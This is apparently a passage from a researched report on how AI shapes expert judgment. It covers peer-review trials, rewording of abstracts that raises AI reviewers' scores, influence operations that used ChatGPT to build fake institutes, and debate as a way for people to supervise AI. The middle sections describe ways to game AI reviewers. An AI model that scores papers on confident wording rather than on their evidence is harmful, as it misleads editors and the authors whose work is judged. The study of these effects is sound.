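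A model can affect the decision on a paper by changing a human reviewer's mind. It can also act as an AI reviewer, which reads the manuscript and produces a review or a score. Authors then have a reason to write for the model.

### Feedback on finished reviews

The mildest of these influences is advice on how to write a review. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering all 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025. The researchers selected 22,467 of the reviews for feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted comments that only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see. It commented on 18,946 of the selected reviews, and most of the rest needed no feedback.

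The AI system's comments to reviewers pointed out vague criticism, unprofessional remarks and questions that the paper already answered. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The system replied that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to be about Llama 3.

Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Revisions added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. However, Thakkar and colleagues had picked those cases from reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions.

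Reviewers' opinions of the papers hardly changed. During the review period, 8.1% of the selected reviewers changed a score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average score change did not differ significantly between the groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none. Given the group sizes, the true difference in acceptance rates could plausibly range from a very small fall to a rise of about three percentage points.

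The developers designed the system to sharpen reviewers' existing criticisms, not to add new ones or change verdicts, and it did not see the reviewers' scores. The trial is therefore good evidence that reviewers accept a model's help in expressing an opinion, but weak evidence about whether they would accept the model's own opinion. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed some of the reviewers, who welcomed help with clarity and resisted comments that challenged their authority as judges. However, people do not always know what has influenced them, as the estate agents in Requarth's column showed.

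### Two policies at ICML 2026

A trial at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, was closer to how reviewers use AI in practice. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies. One banned language models from every stage of reviewing. The other, a permissive policy, let reviewers use them to understand a paper and its background and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review.

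For 16,877 papers, the authors agreed to accept either policy. The organisers moved 1,686 randomly chosen papers from this group to the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy.

| | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

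Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. The difference in ratings shrank by roughly half when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length.

The researchers also randomised reviewers, and 940 papers had at least one reviewer assigned to each policy. On the same paper, the two groups of reviewers gave almost identical scores, with a difference of 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

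The trial compared policies on AI use rather than reviewers who did and did not use AI, so it cannot rule out that AI influences reviewers. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of reviewers reported at least one use that it did not allow.

The size of the effect that the trial can rule out depends on which kind of AI use matters. If any use counts, the survey suggests that the permissive policy raised it by about 69 percentage points. Dividing the upper end of the confidence interval by 0.69 gives an average effect of at most about 0.1 points on the six-point scale. If only AI-written text counts, the limit is looser. A detector classified 48.2% of reviews by reviewers assigned to the ban as fully human-written, compared with 35.4% for the permissive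 policy. Dividing by that difference of 12.8 percentage points gives an effect of up to about half a point in either direction. These limits are rough because both measures of use are imperfect. They suggest that AI help with reading and polishing has little effect on average scores, but leave open whether a reviewer who lets a model draft the criticism ends up with a different opinion.

AI can also influence reviewers without changing the averages. If it led some reviewers to raise their scores and others to lower them, the conference could accept different papers at the same overall rate.

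The NeurIPS conference designed a 2026 experiment that should provide more evidence about how reviewers use AI. It gives consenting reviewers either no AI help, open-ended access to a model, or more structured guidance, and logs their exchanges with the model. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing what kind of help, if any, each reviewer had.

### An earlier estimate of higher scores

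Earlier research found that AI-assisted reviews were more generous. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, studied 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024, the first ICLR whose reviewers could have used ChatGPT. They estimated, using a commercial detector, that at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted.

Scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale than scores in other reviews of the same paper (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19). Because the comparison was between reviews of the same paper, the difference cannot be explained by better papers happening to attract AI-assisted reviewers.

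To estimate the effect on acceptance, the researchers paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. Both papers had the same number of reviews, and all the human scores except one were identical. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

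This method controls for differences between papers better than for differences between reviewers. A reviewer who is short of time or unsure of the topic may be more likely to use AI and also more reluctant to give a low score. The effect on acceptance is surprisingly large given the small change in scores. Papers had about four reviews each, so a rise of 0.14 points in one review raises the average by less than 0.04. The text of AI-assisted reviews might have influenced area chairs in addition to the scores, or the paired papers may have differed in ways that the matching missed.

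The ICML trial is consistent with the ICLR estimate for scores. A difference of 0.14 on ICLR's scale corresponds to about 0.08 on ICML's shorter one. If the permissive policy raised AI use by 69 percentage points, average scores would have differed by about 0.05, too little for the comparison of 940 papers to distinguish from zero. AI assistance may therefore make reviewers slightly more generous, but a large effect from ordinary use looks unlikely.

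### A labelled AI review for every paper

In 2025, the organisers of AAAI-26, a major AI conference, showed reviewers AI-written reviews of the papers they were assessing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones.

The system read each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. All the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 each. They contained no scores or recommendations to accept or reject, and they did not replace any human reviewer.

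Among committee members who answered a survey about an AI review, 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. That is a fair amount of influence for a review that gave no verdict, but nobody measured whether the changes improved their judgment of the paper. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show what the committee would have decided without one. Only 12 of the 1,434 committee responses about AI reviews came from area chairs, who have the most say in the outcome.

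Committee members noticed that human and AI reviews had different gaps. Nearly half (46.6%) agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught.

### How wording changes an AI reviewer's score

If an AI review counts towards a decision, authors can benefit from writing in a way that the model scores highly. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much authors could gain by rewording only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of each paper. The methods and results stayed the same. The study used 80 papers that conferences had rejected, half of them written by AI.

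The researchers collected eight AI reviews of each paper before and after the rewording, and counted a rewording as successful if it produced a statistically significant rise in score. They tried three kinds of rewording, and at least one succeeded for about 38% of the papers. Among the successful cases, the average score rose by 1.31 points out of 10 when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and by 0.88 when GPT-5.4 Mini was.

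Those figures leave out the papers for which rewording failed. If those papers' scores did not change, the average rise across all 80 would be about 0.5 points for Gemini and 0.3 for GPT. Some of the successes are also due to chance. At the threshold the researchers used, about 5% of useless rewordings would pass the test, and up to 14% of papers would pass if each had three attempts. The 38% success rate is well above that. But in a smaller test on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, the success rate was 20% with Gemini and 5% with GPT-5.4 Mini, or one paper, which is no more than chance would produce.

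Rewording the abstract raised the marks for soundness and contribution more than the mark for presentation. A clearer abstract might deserve a better mark for presentation, but the evidence for soundness and contribution was unchanged. One of the three kinds of rewording exaggerated the paper's achievements, so in some cases the model seems to have given the abstract's claims more weight than the paper's results.

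Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that scores rose by an average of 0.45 points when a model rewrote 60 whole papers. This average includes the papers whose scores did not rise, so it is close to the adjusted figures above. Some of the rewrites also added interpretations that the experiments did not support, so the changes were not always purely stylistic.

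*Style over Substance?* varied one feature of the wording at a time in 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 to test which features affect review scores. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each paper, and six AI reviewers scored both. All six gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, by ratios from 1.3 to 7. The table gives the results for three commercial models, with a score of 4.5 out of 10 as the threshold for acceptance.

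| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only the confident version passed | Only the cautious version passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |

Some of these reversals are noise, since an AI reviewer can score the same text differently on another attempt. Gemini's scores varied most, which is probably why so many papers passed only in their cautious version. The imbalance for Claude is much too large to be noise.

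Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for caution. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions also hedged unusually often, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals, and a reader could reasonably take that as a sign that the authors doubted their results. Even so, when the researchers added hedges to the confident versions without changing the surrounding text, the scores fell with all three models they tested.

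The same study compared grammatically correct English typical of native writers with grammatically correct English typical of non-native writers, and found no significant difference in the scores.

Authors may find it hard to predict which changes will raise their scores. The rewrites by Baumann and colleagues contained more hedges and more emphatic words, and still scored higher. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra softened many claims when asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review. An author who makes that request could get a lower score from an AI reviewer.

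### From an AI score to an editor's decision

Li and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could push editors from rejection towards acceptance. However, their experiments measured the scores that models gave and did not test how the reviews affected human editors' decisions.

If an editor averages four review scores, a rise of 1.31 in one of them raises the average by about 0.33 points. That could get a borderline paper accepted, but not one with uniformly poor reviews. AAAI-26 avoided this problem by leaving scores out of its AI reviews. An inflated review could still influence an area chair through its text, since the rewording in the experiments by Li and colleagues also led to more praise and fewer criticisms in at least one example they print.

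An area chair might discount a glowing AI review, especially if the human reviewers disagree with it. She might also ask the model for a second review, but this would help less than she expects, because two of the three kinds of rewording made repeated AI reviews of the same paper agree more closely. An inflated score could therefore look more dependable than the paper's score before rewording.

The AAAI-26 survey shows that some committee members change their evaluations after reading an AI review, and the rewording experiments show that authors can change the content of these reviews. Nobody has yet tested both effects together by giving editors the same paper with either an ordinary or an inflated AI review. Human reviewers respond to wording too, as the clinicians in Boutron's trial did. But an author with several human reviewers has to satisfy different people, whereas Li and colleagues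 found that abstracts reworded for one model often raised scores from another.

### What four AI reviews are worth

Conferences ask for several reviews because different reviewers may make different mistakes. Averaging the scores removes some of the error, but only to the extent that the reviewers err independently.

AI reviewers agree with each other much more than they agree with people. Baumann and colleagues report that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent reviews. Suppose that *n* scores all have the same variance and that every pair has a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n* times the variance of a single score. For independent scores it would be 1 ÷ *n* times. Setting the two equal gives:

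equivalent number of independent reviews = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For four AI reviews with a correlation of 0.49, this is:

4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.49) = 4 ÷ 2.47 ≈ 1.6

Ten such reviews would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and collecting more could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.49, or about two. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either. If their scores had a correlation of 0.3 (a hypothetical figure), four human reviews would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

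The formula treats all agreement as redundancy, though some of it may not be. Four perfect reviewers would give identical scores, and the formula would correctly count them as one review, but the editor would need only one. Agreement is harmful when it comes from shared mistakes. The rewording experiments give some reason to expect shared mistakes, because the same change of style moved several models' scores in the same direction.

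The text of the reviews is also similar. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did, and that the models reused stock questions on unrelated papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase in the human reviews reached even 1%.

Other evidence on agreement with human reviewers is more favourable to AI. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites a system calibrated on earlier ICLR reviews, whose scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two humans' scores agree with each other. In *Style over Substance?*, agreement with human reviewers was 0.882 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.835 between humans.

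The gap between 0.15 and 0.882 probably comes largely from how researchers measure agreement. A correlation depends on whether two reviewers rank papers in the same order. Some other measures reward scores that are close together, and a model can do well on these by giving most papers a score near the human average. In Baumann and colleagues' study, AI reviewers were far more generous than people, with average scores of 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for humans. In the other study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 4.5.

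Both studies also tested how well AI scores separate accepted from rejected papers, and their results match. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing would give 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.71 on its 504 papers. Across 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review, Baumann and colleagues found 0.710 for AI scores and 0.822 for human scores. Reviewers had submitted both kinds of review to ICLR 2026, so area chairs could see both sets of scores. The comparison therefore shows which scores the decisions followed more closely, not necessarily which were right.

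A low correlation with human scores could even be useful if the model finds real problems that people miss, as many AAAI-26 committee members thought it did. In that case, adding one AI review to three human reviews may help more than adding a fourth human review. Replacing all four human reviewers with models is much harder to justify, because the second, third and fourth AI reviews add little to the first.

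### Better reviews or more convincing ones

King and Worthington (2026) make the best case for AI reviewers in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 papers that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their human review as high or very high. These reviewers were therefore a harder comparison for AI than the average conference reviewer.

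Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, first with only the manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions, then with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 compared the AI and human reviews, and former editors of major journals judged a sample without knowing which were written by AI. The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion.

King and Worthington cite earlier comparisons with mixed results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, but two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria. Differences between the models may partly explain the mixed results.

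A judge might prefer a review because it is fluent, thorough and confident, whether or not it is right. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. Area chairs at ICML also rated longer reviews more highly. High ratings for AI reviews may therefore partly reflect their length.

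King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the AI judge was simply favouring text that resembled its own. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The AI reviews' rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviews' rate, and they contained no invented sources. This is evidence of the AI reviews' accuracy rather than their appeal. However, an AI review that made three times as many claims as a human review would contain about as many incorrect ones.

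Respondents to the AAAI-26 survey rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, for identifying technical errors. But they also thought AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors, by 0.22 points, and to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38. These are impressions from people who chose to respond, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. The AI system sometimes misread equations and tables, though Claude Opus 4.8 may do this less often.

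Planted errors are a better test, because the right answer does not depend on anyone's taste. Biswas and colleagues inserted 783 faults into published papers, one at a time. Their system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a model given a single prompt. For faults in correctness, such as errors in the mathematics, it found 76.4%. However, another model judged whether the faults had been found. The study did not test human reviewers on the same papers, but they may also miss most planted faults. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

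A reviewer who objects to everything would find every real fault, so accuracy also depends on how many objections are false. Baumann and colleagues cite false positive rates of up to 35% for AI tools that look for errors in papers. An author can check the manuscript and dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but an area chair with dozens of papers may not have the time, and may take a long list of objections as a sign that something is wrong with the paper. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a study meant to compare the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI reviews at a language-processing conference.

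RapidPeer tells its reviewers to help authors revise, and not to concentrate on whether a paper meets a journal's standard. King and Worthington therefore showed that AI gives better comments on a draft, but not that it gives better advice about what to publish. They also did not measure whether the comments led to better papers.

A reviewer advising on publication has to judge how much each fault matters and whether the work is new and important. AAAI-26's system did worst at this. It found 44.8% of the planted faults that concerned a paper's significance, and weak judgment of novelty and impact was the most frequent complaint in the written comments. A review that listed ten small faults without explaining what the paper had achieved could lead an area chair to reject an important paper, even if every sentence in the review were correct.

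## From individual experts to the opinion of a field

A model might convince a cardiologist that a drug is underrated, but she still treats patients under guidelines that a panel wrote from reviews of many trials. To change what her field believes, the model would have to influence those guidelines or reviews, or persuade a large share of her colleagues. There is no documented case of AI doing this. However, people have used AI to help create a false appearance of expert authority, and some of that material has reached officials.

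### From a paper to a guideline

A claim usually enters a field as a paper. Other researchers cite it, the authors of a review article weigh it against similar studies, and an expert panel uses the reviews to write a guideline. AI lowers some costs at every step:

| Step | What AI makes cheaper | What still resists |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Drafting, and rewriting for another journal after a rejection | Replication and the authors' reputations |
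| Citations | Finding allied papers to cite, and replying to critics | Rival groups who read the cited work |
| Review articles | Searching and summarising | Rules, set in advance, about which studies count |
| Guidelines and panels | Comments tailored to each panel member | Disclosure of interests, and members who disagree |

AI makes both papers and replies easier to write, and the effect on replies may matter more. A critic who spends a week on a careful letter to a journal can now get a fluent rebuttal the same afternoon, and readers who see only the exchange may conclude that the question is open.

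Review articles offer the most leverage, because a few bad studies can change a pooled result. Suppose ten trials of a useless drug, with 200 patients each, show an average benefit of exactly zero. Someone then publishes two fabricated trials of the same size, each with a benefit of 0.6 standard deviations. The simplest method of pooling gives equal weight to trials of equal size:

(10 × 0 + 2 × 0.6) ÷ 12 = 0.1

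With 2,400 patients the standard error is about 0.04, so the useless drug now appears to have a statistically significant benefit. A competent reviewer would notice that two trials disagree sharply with the other ten, and might ask for the patient records. A language model can write up a fake trial in minutes, but no hospital would be able to confirm that it ran the trial.

### How the tobacco industry produced disagreement

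Companies manufactured doubt about established findings long before they had language models. In January 1954, American cigarette makers ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was "no agreement among the authorities" about the cause of lung cancer. That April, the industry's new research committee published a booklet quoting scientists who doubted that smoking caused the disease, and sent it to more than 170,000 doctors.

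The scientists were real, and many of them probably meant what they said. The committee made the field look divided by collecting the doubters and leaving out the evidence that had convinced other scientists. This is close to Breakey's rational manipulation, except that the conclusion was false.

Many doctors did remain unconvinced. The historian Robert Proctor cites a 1960 poll in which only about a third of American doctors agreed that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer. The booklet can't fully explain this, since 43% of the doctors smoked. But the poll shows that a large part of a profession can lag behind its own researchers for years, which is almost all a company needs to delay regulation.

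In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the same methods, and some of the same people, from the debate over tobacco to the debate over climate science. In 1998, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to recruit and train five scientists with no long history in the climate debate to speak to the media. Even a wealthy industry had to find credible people one at a time, and language models have not made real reputations any easier to acquire.

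### Institutes with borrowed names

An organisation that can't recruit respected experts can list them without their permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, whose website claimed that Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama were among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to experts on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online. The site credited one of them, on migration governance, to an Australian professor of food science. It also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

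For *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contacted Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs whom the site listed as an expert. She said she had no connection with the site. The institute rejects the suggestion that it is not a legitimate think tank.

Operators who very likely worked from Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute's articles, most of which few people saw. OpenAI's models did not write the articles, but OpenAI can't see whether another company's models did. OpenAI thinks the operation matters less because of the audience it reached than because it had built a credible-looking institution, which its operators could have used again on a larger scale.

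OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) covers a second Russian operation, involving a front research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre posed as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published seems to have been their own original research.

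Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the account operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, so the AI did less of the persuading than headlines about the case suggest. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

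In their internal reports, the operators boasted that they had faked an email from an education authority in Lima telling schools to hold events that referenced a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warns against taking their claims at face value.

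OpenAI rated this operation 5 on a six-point scale, the highest rating it has given. The scale measures how far a campaign's material spreads, so a rating can rise even if no specialist changes their mind. The people who reacted in this case were journalists and politicians. The closest example of persuading professionals is the Iranian operation in the same report, which used ChatGPT to polish articles about the US-Iran conflict and draft pitches to editors. Editors at small and medium-sized outlets accepted articles by invented authors. They were judging whether an article was worth running, which is an easier test to pass than a specialist's check of a technical claim.

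### A climate paper credited to Grok 3

A paper that contests an established finding is a more direct attempt to influence scientists. *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025) lists Grok 3 beta, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as first author, ahead of four people. It argues that natural causes explain more of recent warming than human emissions do. The journal, *Science of Climate Change*, accepted the paper 12 days after receiving it. Black Dot Research's *Has a new AI-authored paper proven that climate change is a “scam”?* notes that the journal dates from 2021 and aims to "open the view to alternative interpretations" of climate change, so acceptance there is weak evidence of what other climate scientists would think.

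Some of the paper's main arguments fail when checked, although it reads like an ordinary review, with numbers and references throughout. One concerns how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. Cohler and colleagues favour an estimate of about four years, obtained by dividing the carbon in the atmosphere by the 230 billion tonnes that pass through it each year. They contrast this with a figure of more than 100 years, which they attribute to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

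These two figures measure different things. Four years is roughly how long an average molecule stays in the air before the ocean or a plant takes it up, and another molecule usually comes out to replace it. The longer figure describes how slowly the total falls after emissions have raised it, and because of this replacement the total stays high for centuries.

Another argument in the paper is that emissions fell by 0.7 billion tonnes of carbon during the 2020 lockdowns without visibly lowering atmospheric carbon dioxide. Since one part per million contains about 2.1 billion tonnes of carbon, a fall of that size could have lowered the concentration by at most 0.3 parts per million. Ordinary year-to-year variation easily hides a change that small. The paper also puts human emissions since 1750 at about 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon, which is roughly right for carbon dioxide but more than three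 times too high for carbon alone.

A climate scientist could find these faults quickly and would recognise the arguments. The short residence times, for example, come mostly from earlier papers by Demetris Koutsoyiannis and Hermann Harde. A model makes it easier to assemble such material into a new paper, but the paper contains no evidence that is new to specialists.

The AI's name seems to have helped the paper most with the public. Jacob (2025), in *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial*, reports that social media users widely cited the paper as the first "peer-reviewed" climate research led by AI, and that experts worried about people marketing flawed research as neutral and logical. Fact-checkers at Science Feedback gave an "Incorrect" rating to the claim that the paper had shown climate change to be a hoax. A copy is on the Alaska Legislature's website,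 so lawmakers may have seen it, but there is no sign that it changed any climate scientist's mind.

### Comments to regulators and parliaments

Public consultations are easier to enter than journals because anyone can comment. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air-quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which carries a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that agency insiders thought the comments almost certainly influenced the vote.

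That headline goes beyond what anyone has established. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign but confirms that the company offers it to clients. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent their comments and three knew nothing about them. With so few replies, the true share of unauthorised comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) covers a request for an official investigation.

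The board also had other reasons to vote no. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many speakers at the meeting were worried about costs. The consultant behind the campaign says it made "a massive difference", but he has an interest in saying so. Even if he is right, the emails would have influenced the board as a sign of public anger. Nothing suggests that they changed the agency's technical estimate that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

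In Australia, false evidence did reach official documents. *Queensland anti-renewables group cited nonexistent papers in inquiry submissions using AI* (Pam, 2025) quotes a *Guardian* investigation of Rainforest Reserves Australia, a conservation charity that opposes renewable energy. The group's submissions to government inquiries named a wind farm that does not exist and cited articles that the supposed publisher said it had never published. One was a Senate inquiry into climate misinformation. Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists a formal response by Robert Brulle, an American academic, to the group's submission. Renew Economy reports that the committee's final report criticised the group for using AI and fabricating citations.

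The committee caught that submission, but others got through. According to AInauten's *‘Scary’: how misinformation and AI hallucinations are infiltrating Australia’s parliament*, a later *Guardian* analysis found dozens of submissions that misreported real research or invented sources, and some committee reports had already cited submissions with mostly invented sources. This is the best evidence here that AI-written material influenced an official text. However, the reports' writers were covering many subjects outside their training, and a citation does not show that the submission changed a report's conclusions. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) shows, with examples from governments' own documents, that carelessness can produce the same result without any campaign.

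### Attention, fading and opposing arguments

Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The chatbot's arguments cost almost nothing, so the modest saving suggests that most of the money is spent on finding an audience.

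Campaigns often fail at this stage. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that tried to manipulate American debates on technology policy. CyberScoop reports little evidence that anyone outside the campaigns' own networks paid attention. Specialists are even harder to reach, because they have more papers than they can read and tend to choose them by journal and author.

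If she does read one, the effect may not last. In the debater experiments, most of the AI's effect had faded within ten months, and a field usually takes longer than that to revise a guideline. In the meantime she hears the other side from colleagues and referees, some of whom want to prove the new claim wrong, whereas a voter who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes may never hear the opposing case.

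This protection is weaker for practitioners than for researchers. A family doctor does not attend lung cancer conferences, and the tobacco industry sent its booklet to general practitioners as well as specialists. A campaign may delay a change in practice even when it cannot convince the leading researchers.

### A shared slant without a campaign

Specialists who already use a model bring it their own questions, so their attention does not have to be won first. They also return to it before the effect of its last answer has faded. If many members of a profession rely on the same few models, a small slant in those models could affect the field more than a deliberate campaign would.

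Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of a field to read a paper that moves them by 10 points out of 100, and 15% of that shift survives. The field's average opinion moves by:

0.02 × 10 × 0.15 = 0.03 points

Now suppose that 60% of the field regularly uses a model that moves them by only one point, and that regular use sustains the effect. The average moves by 0.6 points, 20 times as much.

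A small change in each expert's opinion can have a larger effect on a panel's vote. If 15 panel members vote independently on whether to recommend a drug, and each has a 45% chance of voting yes, a majority will recommend it about 35% of the time. If a shared slant in their sources raises each member's chance to 50%, a majority will recommend it half the time. If their sources were slanted in different ways, the effects would partly cancel out. Real panels discuss the evidence first, and many require more than a simple majority, so the effect could be smaller.

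A slant that is neither political nor deliberate could come from models' apparent tendencies to overgeneralise trial results and to favour prominent scientists' work. AI reviewers also make correlated judgments, so a paper that fits the models' preferences may get more favourable reviews from several of them. If authors then cite the papers that models suggest, those papers will be even more prominent when later models encounter them.

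There are good reasons to doubt that this gives a whole profession the same slant. Models differ, and Anthropic's Claude models did not overgeneralise in the tests where several others did. Developers also replace their models often, so a slant may disappear or reverse before a field has absorbed it. The covertly slanted chatbot barely changed voters' views over eight weeks, although a specialist would ask about her own subject far more often.

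Researchers could look for a shared slant by comparing hospitals that license different models. They would ask physicians at each hospital the same clinical questions before the models arrive and again a year later, including some on which the models consistently disagree and some on which they agree. If physicians moved toward the answers of their own hospital's model where the models disagree, but opinions did not diverge where the models agree, ordinary differences between hospitals would be an unlikely explanation. Physicians' own impressions would be less useful, because a colleague who confirms an opinion may have got it from the same model.

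## Safeguards: opposing arguments, labels and independent checks

A warning that made experts distrust every AI answer would protect them from a bad model, but it would also stop a good one from correcting them. If a warning had halved how often the dermatology physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues switched to the assistant's answer, it would have prevented eight or nine mistakes but also 55 corrections. A useful safeguard has to reduce how often experts accept incorrect advice by much more than it reduces how often they accept correct advice.

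### How debate and consultancy work

In a debate, two AI advisers argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this format in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If one adviser leaves out a trial that weakens its case, an opponent trying to win will probably bring it up.

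Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran their debates as follows:

1. The judge reads two statements, one true and one false, chooses the one she believes and rates her confidence.
2. The researchers assign one statement to each of two debaters, both played by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Neither debater learns what the judge thinks.
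3. Both debaters write an opening argument of up to 100 words at the same time. In two more rounds, each replies after reading what the other has written.
4. The judge reads the debate, chooses again and gives a new confidence rating.

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. The judge can question it between turns. This is closer to a specialist consulting a chatbot, except that the researchers choose which side the adviser argues.

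The study's 507 human judges were online participants without expertise in the ten scientific and technical topics, which included supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about their topic. The table covers the judges in the basic versions of the two formats.

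| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

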